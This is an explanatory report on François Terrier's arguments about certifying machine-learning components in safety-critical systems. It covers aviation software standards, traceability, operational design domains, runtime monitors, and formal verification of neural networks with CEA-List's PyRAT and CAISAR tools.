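# François Terrier on validating and certifying AI for safety-critical systems

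## Who François Terrier is, and how critical software is certified

François Terrier is a research director at CEA-List, the digital systems institute of France's atomic and alternative energies commission (CEA). He works on validating and certifying artificial intelligence for safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious material or environmental damage. In *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), he argues that engineers can justify every part of a conventional critical program by tracing it to a requirement, and that machine learning breaks this chain of justification. He thinks that risk analysis, mathematical proof, technical standards and regulation can restore enough of it for an authority to accept systems with learned parts. He also thinks that nobody can certify any level of safety without regulation and standards.

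After a doctorate in AI, Terrier spent ten years working on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. Since 1994 he has directed research on system and software engineering. As head of CEA's department for that field, he led the development of open tool chains that cover the process from initial requirements to equipment integration. One of his main interests there was formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, whereas testing checks only some of them.

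In slides for a December 2022 lecture, *Responsable development of AI for industry and society*, Terrier listed expert systems among AI's disappointments, describing them as intuitive to write but complex and hard to maintain. On the same slide he noted the rise of software engineering, which absorbed the AI techniques that had matured. On another he asked whether AI is heading for a third "winter", a collapse of funding and interest like the two before it. He had worked in the field through one such cycle, which probably explains why he looks for the remedy in engineering discipline more than in better learning algorithms.

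In a conversation printed in CEA's magazine, Terrier told a Paris audience in June 2022 that CEA had realised in 2017 that AI would end up in industrial systems and would need guarantees there. CEA began its strategy on trusted AI in 2018 and put him in charge of building the programme in 2019. According to *François Terrier*, a speaker profile for the 2025 technology event SIDO Lyon, he took over CEA's wider AI programme in 2020. In 2022 he became director of programmes for all of CEA-List.

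The 2025 profile lists Terrier as research director, CEA senior fellow for AI and programme director at CEA-List. He no longer seems to head CEA-List's AI programme, since CEA gave that title to Cédric Gouy-Pailler in August 2026, in *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026). In May 2026 the national research centre CNRS, on its page *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)*, listed Terrier as one of that programme's three directors, with Massih-Reza Amini of CNRS and Karteek Alahari of the computer science institute Inria. The programme has 73 million euros for 2023 to 2029. According to *PEPR IA*, an account by the Paris-Saclay computer science laboratory LISN, Terrier was also one of the three people who set the programme up. They drew its nine research topics from 252 responses to a national consultation.

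The record of Terrier's own views is small:

- the public conversation of 11 June 2022 with the novelist Raphaël Granier de Cassagnac, of which CEA published extracts that October;
- a workshop paper on the French research programme Confiance.ai, by Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier (2022), *The wall of safety for AI*;
- the lecture slides, dated 9 December 2022;
- the 2023 paper, a few pages long, which accompanied invited talks on 6 June and 21 August 2023.

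The slides are fragments and sometimes only slogans, and the workshop paper has three authors, so this report must rely mostly on the 2023 paper, which predates the final text of the European Union's AI Act. Terrier's colleagues, not Terrier, wrote the papers on PyRAT and CAISAR, the institute's verification tools for neural networks.

### CEA-List and Confiance.ai

CEA-List employs about 1,000 engineers, researchers and technicians at Paris-Saclay and Grenoble, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025). Its work on trust in AI grew out of CEA's decades of research on software safety and security, as the institute explains in *Responsible artificial intelligence*. Much of what Terrier proposes for AI extends that older research.

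Confiance.ai was the attempt to do this with industry and at scale. It started in January 2021. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* lists its thirteen founding members: the companies Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo, and the research bodies CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. IRT SystemX led the programme, and the state investment plan France 2030 funded it. Terrier said the budget was 45 million euros over four years and that 35 people from CEA took part.

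The members wanted methods and tools that would let each company qualify AI within its own engineering process. Braunschweig and colleagues stated that the programme would not deliver "certified" applications. They divided the work by the stages of building a learned component (managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it) and added a strand on certification. The first year covered neural networks in low-criticality uses, for example with a human still in the loop. Airbus, Renault, Safran and Valeo supplied the first use cases. Each company that supplied one had to give the programme access to its development process, source code and training data, which some could not do without revealing secrets.

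Renault had a neural network that classified the quality of chassis welds from pictures very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it. The partners felt that arguments for trusting such a network were missing, so the programme set out to build them. Researchers added blur, dead pixels and changes of lighting to the pictures and measured how the error grew. They also used explanation methods to show which part of the weld had led to a decision. Braunschweig and colleagues conceded that this left open which disturbances were relevant and how strong a realistic one would be. When CEA-List described the case again in March 2024, it reported a first end-to-end evaluation of the method, but did not report that the managers had come to trust the network.

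The programme ended in September 2024. Its successor, the European Trustworthy AI Association, is a non-profit founded in Brussels in September 2025. Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales led the year of preparation; CEA was not among the leaders. In *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), the association says it inherited more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 engineering tools, which it now maintains under open-source licences. It had more than 30 member organisations by November 2025. In one of its open competitions, on weld inspection for a large European car maker, entrants raised an overall "trust score" from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. The sponsor picks the metrics behind such a score, so the gain shows progress towards one manufacturer's criteria, which an authority may or may not accept.

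### One requirement, from the aircraft to the authority

Terrier describes the development of conventional critical software as a descent from requirements to functions, sub-functions and actions, in which developers deduce and justify each instruction and value. Civil aviation sets out this process in detail in its usual software standard, DO-178C. In 2011 the standards body RTCA published DO-178C, the current version of a document from 1981, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to comply with the rules. The European regulator, EASA, gives closely matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D*.

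Take a flight guidance system, which computes steering commands for an aircraft. Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 Case Studies*, a NASA-commissioned report, used one with two channels as their worked example. Suppose, to simplify a good deal, that the aircraft maker wants the two channels never to steer at the same moment. That sentence is a *specification*: a statement, ideally in mathematical form, of what a component must and must not do. If L(t) means that the left channel is sending commands at time t, and R(t) the same for the right, then the mathematical form is

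for every time t: not (L(t) and R(t)).

Before anyone writes code, safety engineers assess how bad a violation would be. Their assessment sets the software level, from A for the most severe consequences down to D, and the level determines which objectives the developer has to meet.

The requirement is then refined in several steps. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) describes these steps for DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. Developers first write high-level requirements for the software, for example that a channel may send commands only while the selector switch assigns control to it. From these they derive an architecture and low-level requirements, such as "if the selector value is not this channel's number, set the output flag to 0". A programmer turns that into a line of source code, and a compiler turns the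 source code into the executable program that runs on the aircraft's computer. Anyone who later asks why that line contains a 0 can follow the links back to what the aircraft maker wanted.

Some requirements don't come from a higher-level requirement. The aircraft maker never specified what a channel should do if the selector signal arrives corrupted, so the developers decide that the channel should stay silent. They record this as a "derived" requirement, which reviewers then have to examine on its own merits.

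*Verification* is checking that a component meets its specification. Reviewers and analysts compare each layer with the one above it, and testers run the executable program on test cases taken from the requirements. These cover normal conditions and abnormal ones, such as a selector that flips several times a second or the corrupted signal. The developers then check the testing itself. One analysis checks whether every requirement has a test. Another, structural coverage analysis, checks whether the tests have exercised the structure of the code, by criteria that grow stricter with the software level. If a branch of the code never ran, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not run in normal operation. This analysis would reveal a forgotten maintenance mode that switches on both channels.

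All of this can succeed and still produce a bad system. For example, the rule "never both" permits a flight guidance system in which neither channel ever steers, so a program could pass every test of that rule and give the pilots no guidance. *Validation* is checking that the system does what its users and its setting need, which includes checking that the specification was right. In aviation, much of this happens at the system level, in the process that sets the software team's requirements.

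*Qualification* means showing with evidence that a component, tool or system is fit for a stated use. If the developers use a program instead of a human reviewer to check the output flags, an error in that program could hide an error in the flight software. The developers may therefore have to qualify the program as well, and a separate document, DO-330, covers how. Terrier tends to write "qualification" and "certification" side by side. For a weld inspector in a factory, where no aviation-style authority is involved, "qualification" is usually the relevant word.

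*Certification* is the formal acceptance by an authority or accredited body that a system meets the safety rules for its use. The developer gives the authority a plan for meeting each objective, and later a summary of what it did. It must also provide the requirements, code, test results and other records on request. The FAA accepts the guidance program only as part of an aircraft, engine or item of equipment. In *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, a presentation for a French research group on certifying machine learning, Pagetti (2022) defined certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system complies with the regulations. That seems right, because the tests and traces matter as support for an argument, and an examiner can reject the argument even when every test has passed.

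### What DO-333 allows

A proof can establish that software obeys a rule with "never" in it, which no finite set of tests can do in general. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, gives developers a recognised way to use such proofs. The NASA report *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* notes that developers can now get credit for formal methods towards certification without first justifying them as an alternative method. They still have to apply the supplement together with DO-178C, because the FAA does not accept it on its own.

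Brown and colleagues described the supplement while a committee was still drafting it. An analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, which means it never declares a property true when it may be false. Brown and colleagues distinguish three families of technique, and Cofer and Miller tried all three on their flight guidance system. A theorem prover builds a mathematical argument for the property. A model checker explores every behaviour of a model. For the two channels, it would either confirm that they never steer together or produce a sequence of events after which they do. Abstract interpretation computes a set guaranteed to contain every output a program can produce from a given set of inputs, without running each case.

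Under the draft, developers could use such analyses instead of reviews of requirements, design and source code, and instead of some tests, such as those for the longest time a program can take to run. If they proved a property of the source code, they also had to show that it still held after translation into the executable program. A reviewer had to confirm that the formula captured what the original sentence meant. Testing remained mandatory as the primary means of verifying the executable program.

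The most awkward condition concerns missing requirements. A proof can show that a requirement holds in every possible case, but not whether another requirement is missing. Brown and colleagues therefore wanted developers to demonstrate that their requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. If the team had forgotten the corrupted selector signal, this check should have exposed the gap. Developers who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis.

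## Why machine learning breaks the usual safety argument

Terrier's claim that machine learning breaks the chain from requirement to code rests on four premises. He does not number them himself, and they are spread over the 2023 paper and the 2022 slides:

1. In a conventional program, engineers can justify every value by a requirement. In a trained neural network they cannot.
2. Developers rarely specify what a learned component should do. They give examples instead.
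3. Tests cannot cover all possible inputs, and engineers have no agreed measure of how much a set of tests covers.
4. AI developers treat a learned component as software, while safety engineers treat it as a physical system, so the two groups ask for different evidence.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) covered many of the same topics two years earlier. Engineers from Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales, the railway operator SNCF and elsewhere wrote it within DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. Nobody from CEA contributed, so the white paper is a useful check on Terrier, but it isn't fully independent. Several of these companies also founded Confiance.ai, and Rodolphe Gelin of Renault, who co-wrote Terrier's workshop paper, reviewed the text.

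### Values that nobody chose

Unlike the 0 in the flight guidance program, a neural network's weights come from an algorithm that adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs on training examples are close to the desired ones. No requirement mentions any single weight. Terrier writes about the final value of a "hyper-parameter", probably meaning a weight, though the term usually refers to a setting that developers choose, such as the number of layers. He says tracing this value to a requirement fails because no usable record links the two and because the requirement was too vague to begin with.

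Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* and described the same reversal, in which a learning algorithm infers from data the rules that programmers would otherwise write. This is less of a problem for some learned models than for others. Delseny and colleagues point out that an engineer can read a decision tree from root to leaf and turn it into a full set of low-level requirements, although its thresholds still come from data.

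Certification may not need every value to be traceable. Aviation already accepts some parts that nobody traces this way. A Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, depends heavily on empirical data about the noise, and a dedicated standard prescribes how to validate the filter. Commercial processors are so complex that aircraft makers treat them partly as black boxes. Confidence in them comes from long and widespread use, a falling rate of known errors, and tests of the software that runs on them.

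Delseny and colleagues doubted that either precedent would carry over. The filter has few inputs and contains a model of the physics. A learned component that does one task in one product will never build up the kind of service record a processor has. But they also suggested that a complete proof of the top-level requirements might let developers skip some of the intermediate steps. So Terrier is right that the trace is missing, but developers can also earn an authority's confidence in other ways.

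### Requirements by example

In his slides, Terrier contrasts the step-by-step refinement of requirements into actions with informal requirements given "par l'exemple" (by example), followed by trial and error. Delseny and colleagues show why developers resort to examples. For example, if a car must detect pedestrians, a developer could start from the dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot, but that leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary defines a person as a "human", which is just another word to define and doesn't specify a pattern of pixels.

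They responded by making the training data part of the specification and holding it to the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency. This is more constructive than Terrier's complaint, but a complete dataset would have to represent everything the system may encounter, and they concede that nobody can demonstrate this when the population's distribution is unknown. Training can also add behaviour that nobody asked for. Unlike derived requirements, this behaviour is not recorded, so someone first has to identify it.

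Terrier makes the same two complaints about rule-based AI, concerning tracing and specification. Each rule is readable, but developers assemble the rules without deriving them step by step from a stated function. He seems to overstate the problem. According to Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, simple rule-based systems, such as those for predictive maintenance, have already passed certification under existing standards. Thales sees a need for new methods only for more complex symbolic systems, such as adaptive planners. The size and structure of the rule base seem to matter more than the use of rules itself.

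### Tests without a measure of coverage

Structural coverage analysis reveals little about a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code, and a single picture may be enough to cover all of it. Only the numbers differ between inputs, and there are far too many combinations to try. Even a nine-by-nine-pixel black-and-white picture has 2^81 possible versions, or about 2.4 × 10^24.

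Testers of ordinary software handle large input spaces by dividing them into classes whose members should all reveal the same fault, then testing a few members of each. Delseny and colleagues found it extremely difficult to define such classes for pixels. They discussed a substitute called neuron coverage, which counts how many of a network's neurons the tests have activated, but still listed the choice of a coverage measure as an open problem. They also pointed out, though Terrier doesn't, that mass testing needs an automatic source of correct answers, and that a program that could reliably detect whether a picture contains a pedestrian would already have solved the original task.

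Thales now includes an analysis of how well the tests cover operating conditions such as weather or lighting. This is probably the more useful measure, since it concerns the conditions the system will face in use, but it depends on someone having listed the right ones.

### Software or physical system

Terrier makes his remark about the two communities in a single line on a slide, without evidence. The DEEL white paper provides some. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers random errors in hardware but only systematic errors in software. Systematic errors always recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. A learned model has both kinds of error, so Delseny and colleagues proposed writing an acceptable error rate into its specification, as engineers do for hardware.

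In their example, an AI developer reports that a network misses one obstacle in a thousand, while a safety engineer wants to know how many times it fails per hour. The network fails 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 times an hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, but only 0.001 times an hour in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. It therefore fails sixty times as often in the city, which can't be determined from its accuracy on a fixed set of pictures. Training also usually penalises all errors alike, although missing a pedestrian may kill someone and braking for nothing usually won't.

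### Terrier's three cases

Terrier thinks formal methods can still be useful for AI, but that what they can prove depends on the specification available. He distinguishes three cases.

The rules and constraints in symbolic AI have an unambiguous mathematical meaning, so tools can reason about them. But there are many of them, often without any hierarchy, and no statement of what the whole system should do. Terrier wants developers and validation specialists to work together from the start, if possible in formal design languages that guarantee consistency, completeness or safety properties by construction. CEA does this with its tool Colibri. In a Renault case at Confiance.ai, the partners wanted to check that the rules of an expert system for crossing intersections were complete and consistent.

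Learned components with a formal specification are typically control systems, whose inputs are quantities with a known meaning, such as the distance to another aircraft. Terrier's example is the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Engineers can write the required behaviour mathematically and check whether the network satisfies it. He considers this achievable in theory, but the number of cases a solver has to examine grows very quickly.

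Some learned components, such as those for image recognition, have no formal specification. Engineers can still define a set of disturbances, such as a range of brightness levels, and try to prove that the network's decision stays the same across all of them. Such a proof shows that the decision is stable, but not that it is correct. Terrier adds that formal analysis can help explain a network by identifying the features it uses to classify.

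### A simulator as the specification

Terrier suggests that some components could move from the last group into the one before it if developers train the network on simulated data, because the simulator can then serve as the formal specification. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues at CEA and Inria developed this approach in *CAMUS* (2019).

Nobody can describe the set of all images that contain pedestrians. A simulator, however, builds each image from a list of parameters: the road, the weather, the number of pedestrians and where they stand. Call such a list s, and the image that the simulator makes from it g(s). A perception network p receives the image and has to recover the list. The requirement is then

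for every s: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε,

which means that the recovered parameters never differ from the true ones by more than a small tolerance ε. Pedestrians now have a definition, namely whatever the simulator draws when its parameters call for one. A proof would cover every image the simulator could ever produce, including those that nobody generated. A separate component decides how to drive on the basis of the recovered parameters, so engineers can verify it again for another country's traffic rules without touching the perception network.

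Girard-Satabin and colleagues demonstrated the set-up on a toy problem. Their simulator was a short script that placed one-pixel obstacles on a small black-and-white image. The network had to order a change of direction whenever an obstacle lay in the bottom half of the image, and never otherwise. They translated the network and both requirements into logical formulas for standard solvers, but left the experimental results to a later version of the paper. They also left open how to encode a realistic simulator, which is the hard part. The toy problem already had a formal specification, because "every pixel is 0 or 1" describes all possible images.

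The method does not validate the simulator, which is in effect a very long requirement that someone still has to check. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require its images to be realistic and to cover sufficiently varied situations, but the proof cannot establish either. They mention a fatal accident in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A proof would have covered that case only if the simulator included white trucks and bright skies and made them look as similar as they did in the real camera's images. They also show how to state one property for several simulators, which should expose the quirks of any one of them but not an omission they all share.

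### The operational design domain

Even if no specification can cover the whole world, developers can state the conditions they designed a system to work in, called its *operational design domain* (ODD). Terrier's slides illustrate the concept with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, a car using Autopilot hit a semitrailer turning across its lanes near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, and the car's driver died. The board blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads. This road had intersections and private driveways, but the software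 let drivers switch Autopilot on there, even though the car had the satellite positioning and map data to recognise the type of road. BloombergNEF reported that the board's chairman said the system "worked as designed", but for a limited range of environments.

Terrier quotes the NTSB's subsequent recommendation that manufacturers build in safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. This fits his argument, because an ODD that exists only in a manual does not restrict how the system is used.

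Terrier wants developers to start with a model of the risks, including those peculiar to AI, and use it to specify the ODD. If the analysis shows that the sensors cannot reliably detect crossing traffic, for example, developers can exclude roads with intersections. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes the reverse process, in which experts start from the ODD and possible malfunctions and derive hazardous scenarios. In practice developers will have to repeat both steps several times, since they can easily miss a hazard outside the first draft of the ODD. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore treats the validity and completeness of the ODD as something to assess separately.

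More recent work builds on the ODD. Thales derives it both by narrowing down the operating conditions of the whole system and by analysing the data, so that the training examples match the intended use. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) adds the ODD to safety checks during operation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the concept from vehicles to AI in general, including models that handle several kinds of data, because most assessments cover a system's general properties but not where it will operate.

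This makes the conditions of use more precise, but it does not define a pedestrian. The conditions can also change quickly. Thales gives the example of an enemy who covers tanks with vegetation overnight, so a detector trained on how they looked before misses them.

### From the verified network to the device

Many critical systems run on small computers built into machines. Terrier titles his discussion of these systems "starting from scratch!" He fears that work done after verification may invalidate the verification results, and he names three problems.

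The first is compression, in which engineers shrink a network to fit the device, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. Terrier's slides include reductions by a factor of 10 or 100. The compressed network is a different function from the one they verified, and Terrier asks whether anyone knows how to check that it still conforms, as DO-333 requires after compilation. Delseny and colleagues warn that a mathematical property of the network may no longer hold after a change from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers.

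Deployment on real hardware can affect a network's results or their timing, because the network will rely on special calculation libraries and accelerators, run across parallel processors under an operating system, and share the machine with programs of other levels of criticality. Thales reruns the design-stage tests on the target device, adds further tests, and measures the worst-case running time, memory and power consumption. These checks should catch a drop in performance, but they do not prove that properties proved before deployment still hold on the device.

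Finally, hardware develops faults. A disturbance can flip a bit in memory and change one of the network's weights, and a large network uses a lot of memory. Terrier mostly raises questions here rather than offering solutions. He asks which methods of detecting and correcting errors would suit AI, and lists memory protection for image-processing networks among CEA's research topics.

### Arguing safety without tracing the weights

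A critic could accept all four premises and still deny that they prevent certification. Safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers might measure how often the system fails, or surround the network with conventional parts that keep the system safe whatever the network's weights are.

Engineers can show that a system is safe enough by measuring its failure rate, provided the tolerable rate is not too low. For automatic emergency braking, a car industry standard suggests using field data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, then calculating how many kilometres of data would show that the system does better. This approach is impractical for the most critical functions on large aircraft, which must be lost less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from tests alone would take about three billion hours without a failure,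 or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

One classical bound in learning theory limits how much a model's error in operation can differ from its error in training. The bound is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of model complexity to number of examples. Delseny and colleagues calculated that a model with a complexity of 10^5 would need 10^15 examples to keep the difference to 10^−5. They note that tighter bounds exist in some cases, but they know of no general way to infer error rates in operation from error rates on a dataset.

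The architectural argument is better. Engineers let the network control the system while a simple monitor watches it. If the monitor detects danger, it hands control to a conventional controller that performs less well but that engineers can certify in the usual way, so nobody needs to justify the network's individual weights. Delseny and colleagues go further, arguing that if a model's error rate is far above the acceptable risk, developing the model more rigorously is irrelevant and the system needs an independent safeguard. Thales expects such checks during operation to compensate increasingly for what engineers cannot establish at design time.

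Terrier can reply that the monitor needs a specification too. A few lines of code can check the rule that two flight guidance channels must never steer together, but a monitor for "no pedestrian overlooked" would have to detect pedestrians itself. Developers often choose machine learning because no conventional method performs as well, which leaves them without a good backup. They could use a second network, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs exist, but Delseny and colleagues considered them a research topic without guaranteed reliability. The backup must also reach a safe state in time, which is harder for an aircraft that has to keep flying than for a train that can often stop.

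Terrier doesn't reject monitoring; his slides list real-time risk monitoring among CEA's main lines of research. But the objection does refute his first premise if the premise means that an authority could never accept a component whose values nobody can trace. It doesn't refute his point about specification, because someone still has to define what counts as a failure or a danger before anyone can count failures or monitor for danger.

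## What can be proved about a neural network

Terrier thinks formal methods for AI are where formal methods for ordinary software were in the 1980s, and he expects a similar outcome. He points out that certification processes in aviation, rail and nuclear power now recommend formal methods, and quotes the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who wrote in 1979 that "program verification is bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof and reusing it, and that nobody would do this for the long, dull proof of a program.

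Program proof has advanced further since Terrier wrote. Eighty AI agents from Google DeepMind proved that the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal meets its main security guarantees, as Baba Aissa reported in *À la recherche de la preuve parfaite* (2026).

However, the older tools do not carry over directly to neural networks. In *CAISAR*, Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) tried Frama-C, an established platform for analysing C programs, on simple questions about neural networks. It did not scale, and a naive tool written specifically for networks soon did better.

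### From a set of inputs to a proof

CEA-List's own specialised tool is PyRAT, in development since 2019. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, explain how it works. A network N turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The user states a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and PyRAT tries to prove that

N(X) ⊆ Y,

which means that every input in X leads to an output in Y.

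The usual test case is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the standard version, which has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. A network receives five numbers about the two aircraft and gives a score to each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" or one of four turns. The advice with the lowest score wins. Researchers have written ten properties for these networks. Property 1 covers a distant and much slower intruder:

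- X: the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres), the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less.
- Y: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.

This is precise but quite weak. It limits only one of the five scores, so a network could satisfy it and still output a command to turn.

Computing N(X) exactly generally takes too long (for the most common kind of network, the problem is NP-complete). PyRAT therefore uses abstract interpretation to compute a larger set that is certain to contain N(X). If the larger set fits inside Y, so does N(X).

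The simplest way to build such a set is to give each number its own interval and push the intervals through the network layer by layer. This is fast but ignores how the numbers depend on each other. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. Most neurons in a network depend on the same inputs, so these errors build up quickly.

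*Zonotopes* preserve many of these connections. PyRAT writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns ε0, ε1 and so on, each between −1 and 1 inclusive. An input between 2 and 6 becomes 4 + 2ε0. PyRAT can then calculate any layer exactly if it only multiplies by weights and adds, and x − x comes out as 0.

Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which this decides the matter. Suppose the user wants to prove that y0 ≤ y1, and the analysis has produced

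y0 = 3ε0 + 2ε1 − 2 and y1 = ε0 + 2ε1.

Taken separately, y0 lies in [−7, 3] and y1 in [−3, 3]. These intervals don't settle the question, because they allow y0 = 3 together with y1 = −3. But both numbers contain the same 2ε1, which cancels when PyRAT subtracts one from the other:

y0 − y1 = 2ε0 − 2, which lies in [−4, 0].

The difference is never positive, so y0 ≤ y1 always holds.

The difficulty comes from the steps between these layers. Many networks use a function called ReLU there, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If PyRAT knows that x is always positive or always negative, ReLU is a straight line and causes no trouble. If x can be either, the neuron is "unstable", and PyRAT has to cover the bend in the function with a slanted band. For x between l < 0 and u > 0, the band is

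y = ax + b/2 + (b/2)ε, where a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l),

and ε is a new unknown. For x between −1 and 1 this gives y = x/2 + 1/4 + ε/4. The band contains the true output for every x, but also values that ReLU never produces, such as −1/2 at x = −1. A more precise variant, the constrained zonotope, cuts these off by adding the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, at the price of slower calculation.

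### Splitting the problem

Every unstable neuron adds some approximation error. After a few layers, the computed set may be too wide to fit inside Y even though N(X) fits. In that case PyRAT returns "unknown", and it can divide the problem into smaller ones.

PyRAT can split the range of an input into parts and analyse each part separately, splitting again where necessary, until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. It splits the input that seems to influence the property most. Terrier co-wrote the 2022 workshop paper on this selection rule with Serge Durand and three others.

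Cutting inputs works well when there are five of them, but not for pictures, where thousands of inputs interact. For pictures, PyRAT can split on neurons instead. It analyses the network once assuming an unstable neuron receives a negative number and once assuming it receives a positive one. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the band disappears. With unlimited time this always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n cases.

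Splitting lets PyRAT settle many more checks on ACAS Xu. Lemesle and colleagues ran 186 checks, each testing one property on one network. Using plain zonotopes without splitting, PyRAT proved 4 and found counterexamples for 13. With constrained zonotopes and input splitting, it proved 138, found counterexamples for 47 and left one undecided, in about 49 minutes altogether.

A proof also has to account for rounding, since computers don't calculate with exact real numbers. On an ordinary processor, PyRAT rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the exact result stays inside the range. On a graphics processor (GPU), which users need for large networks, PyRAT can't control the rounding and loses this guarantee.

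Even the careful mode proves properties of the ideal mathematical network, while the deployed network introduces its own rounding errors. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. This discrepancy hardly matters for outputs far from the limit, but it supports Terrier's worry about what happens to a verified network during deployment.

### Local robustness

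Image recognition has no formal specification, so researchers usually start from a picture they have, x0, and ask whether small changes to it can alter the decision. A network is *locally robust* at x0 if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x0‖∞ ≤ δ: N(x′) and N(x0) give the highest score to the same class.

The condition on the left means that no single pixel value changes by more than δ.

Such a proof covers far more cases than any test could. One set of competition problems uses pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and each value can stay the same or move up or down by one step on a scale of 256. With 3,072 values, that makes more than 10^1,465 possible pictures, though practically all of them look the same as the original to a person.

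Local robustness is harder to prove than the ACAS Xu properties. Lemesle and colleagues used PyRAT to check a network with 2.5 million parameters on 100 pictures. With 100 seconds for each picture, PyRAT proved robustness for 32, found counterexamples for 12 and left 56 undecided. It did much better on industrial pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, in work that included Confiance.ai, where the developers had trained the networks to make verification easier. Those networks were 95% accurate, and PyRAT proved them robust to small changes on more than 90% of the test pictures. Developers who want proofs should probably plan for them before training.

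### The mooring lines

Terrier's industrial example is a network made for the engineering company Technip Energies that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. He writes, without giving figures, that the analysis formally demonstrated that the network complies with its specification and is robust to realistic disturbances.

Lemesle and colleagues checked four safety properties over wide ranges of inputs on a network with seven inputs, five outputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons, or about 1,600 parameters. Zonotopes alone proved none of the properties, because between 60% and 100% of the neurons were unstable. With input splitting, PyRAT proved all four in 95 seconds, although one property took 10,113 separate analyses. An exact encoding of the network, which PyRAT passed to an optimisation solver, took only six seconds. The same encoding proved just 22 of the 186 ACAS Xu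 checks, so much of its speed here comes from the network's small size.

These figures support the first half of Terrier's claim, but only for the four properties. Lemesle and colleagues do not state the properties in full, so a reader can't judge whether these amount to a specification of the detector. They also report no robustness results for this network.

### What CAISAR adds

PyRAT checks one property at a time, in a format better suited to the tool than to the engineer. CAISAR, CEA-List's open-source platform, is an interface between the engineer and the tool. In *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), Alberti, Bobot and colleagues describe three improvements.

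CAISAR lets engineers write properties in the original units, such as feet and feet per second. The ACAS Xu networks take normalised values, calculated by subtracting an average and dividing by a range. The files that researchers give to verifiers normally contain the converted numbers, and the conversion is done elsewhere, where nobody checks it. In CAISAR, the engineer writes both the original limits and the conversion into the specification, and the platform adds the conversion to the network as extra operations.

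A property can also involve several networks. In one of their examples, the property is that two networks, given the same five inputs, never differ by more than 0.125 in their first output. Proving such a property would answer Terrier's question of whether a compressed network still behaves like the one engineers verified.

Finally, CAISAR translates a single specification for nine verification tools, so users can compare the answers without rewriting the problem for each tool.

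Alberti and colleagues tested verifiers on the ten ACAS Xu properties, using selected networks and a limit of roughly four minutes for most properties. PyRAT settled six of the ten with normalised inputs, but only two when the specification included the normalisation. The extra operations made it too slow, though it gave no wrong answers. Another verifier, nnenum, settled all ten in the first case and seven in the second, crashing on the other three.

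The verifiers did worse on properties that involve two networks. In one, the output of the first network feeds into the second, and PyRAT and nnenum both ran out of time after an hour. Engineers can now also state the property that Terrier needs for compressed networks, which compares two networks, but every verifier timed out on it in these tests.

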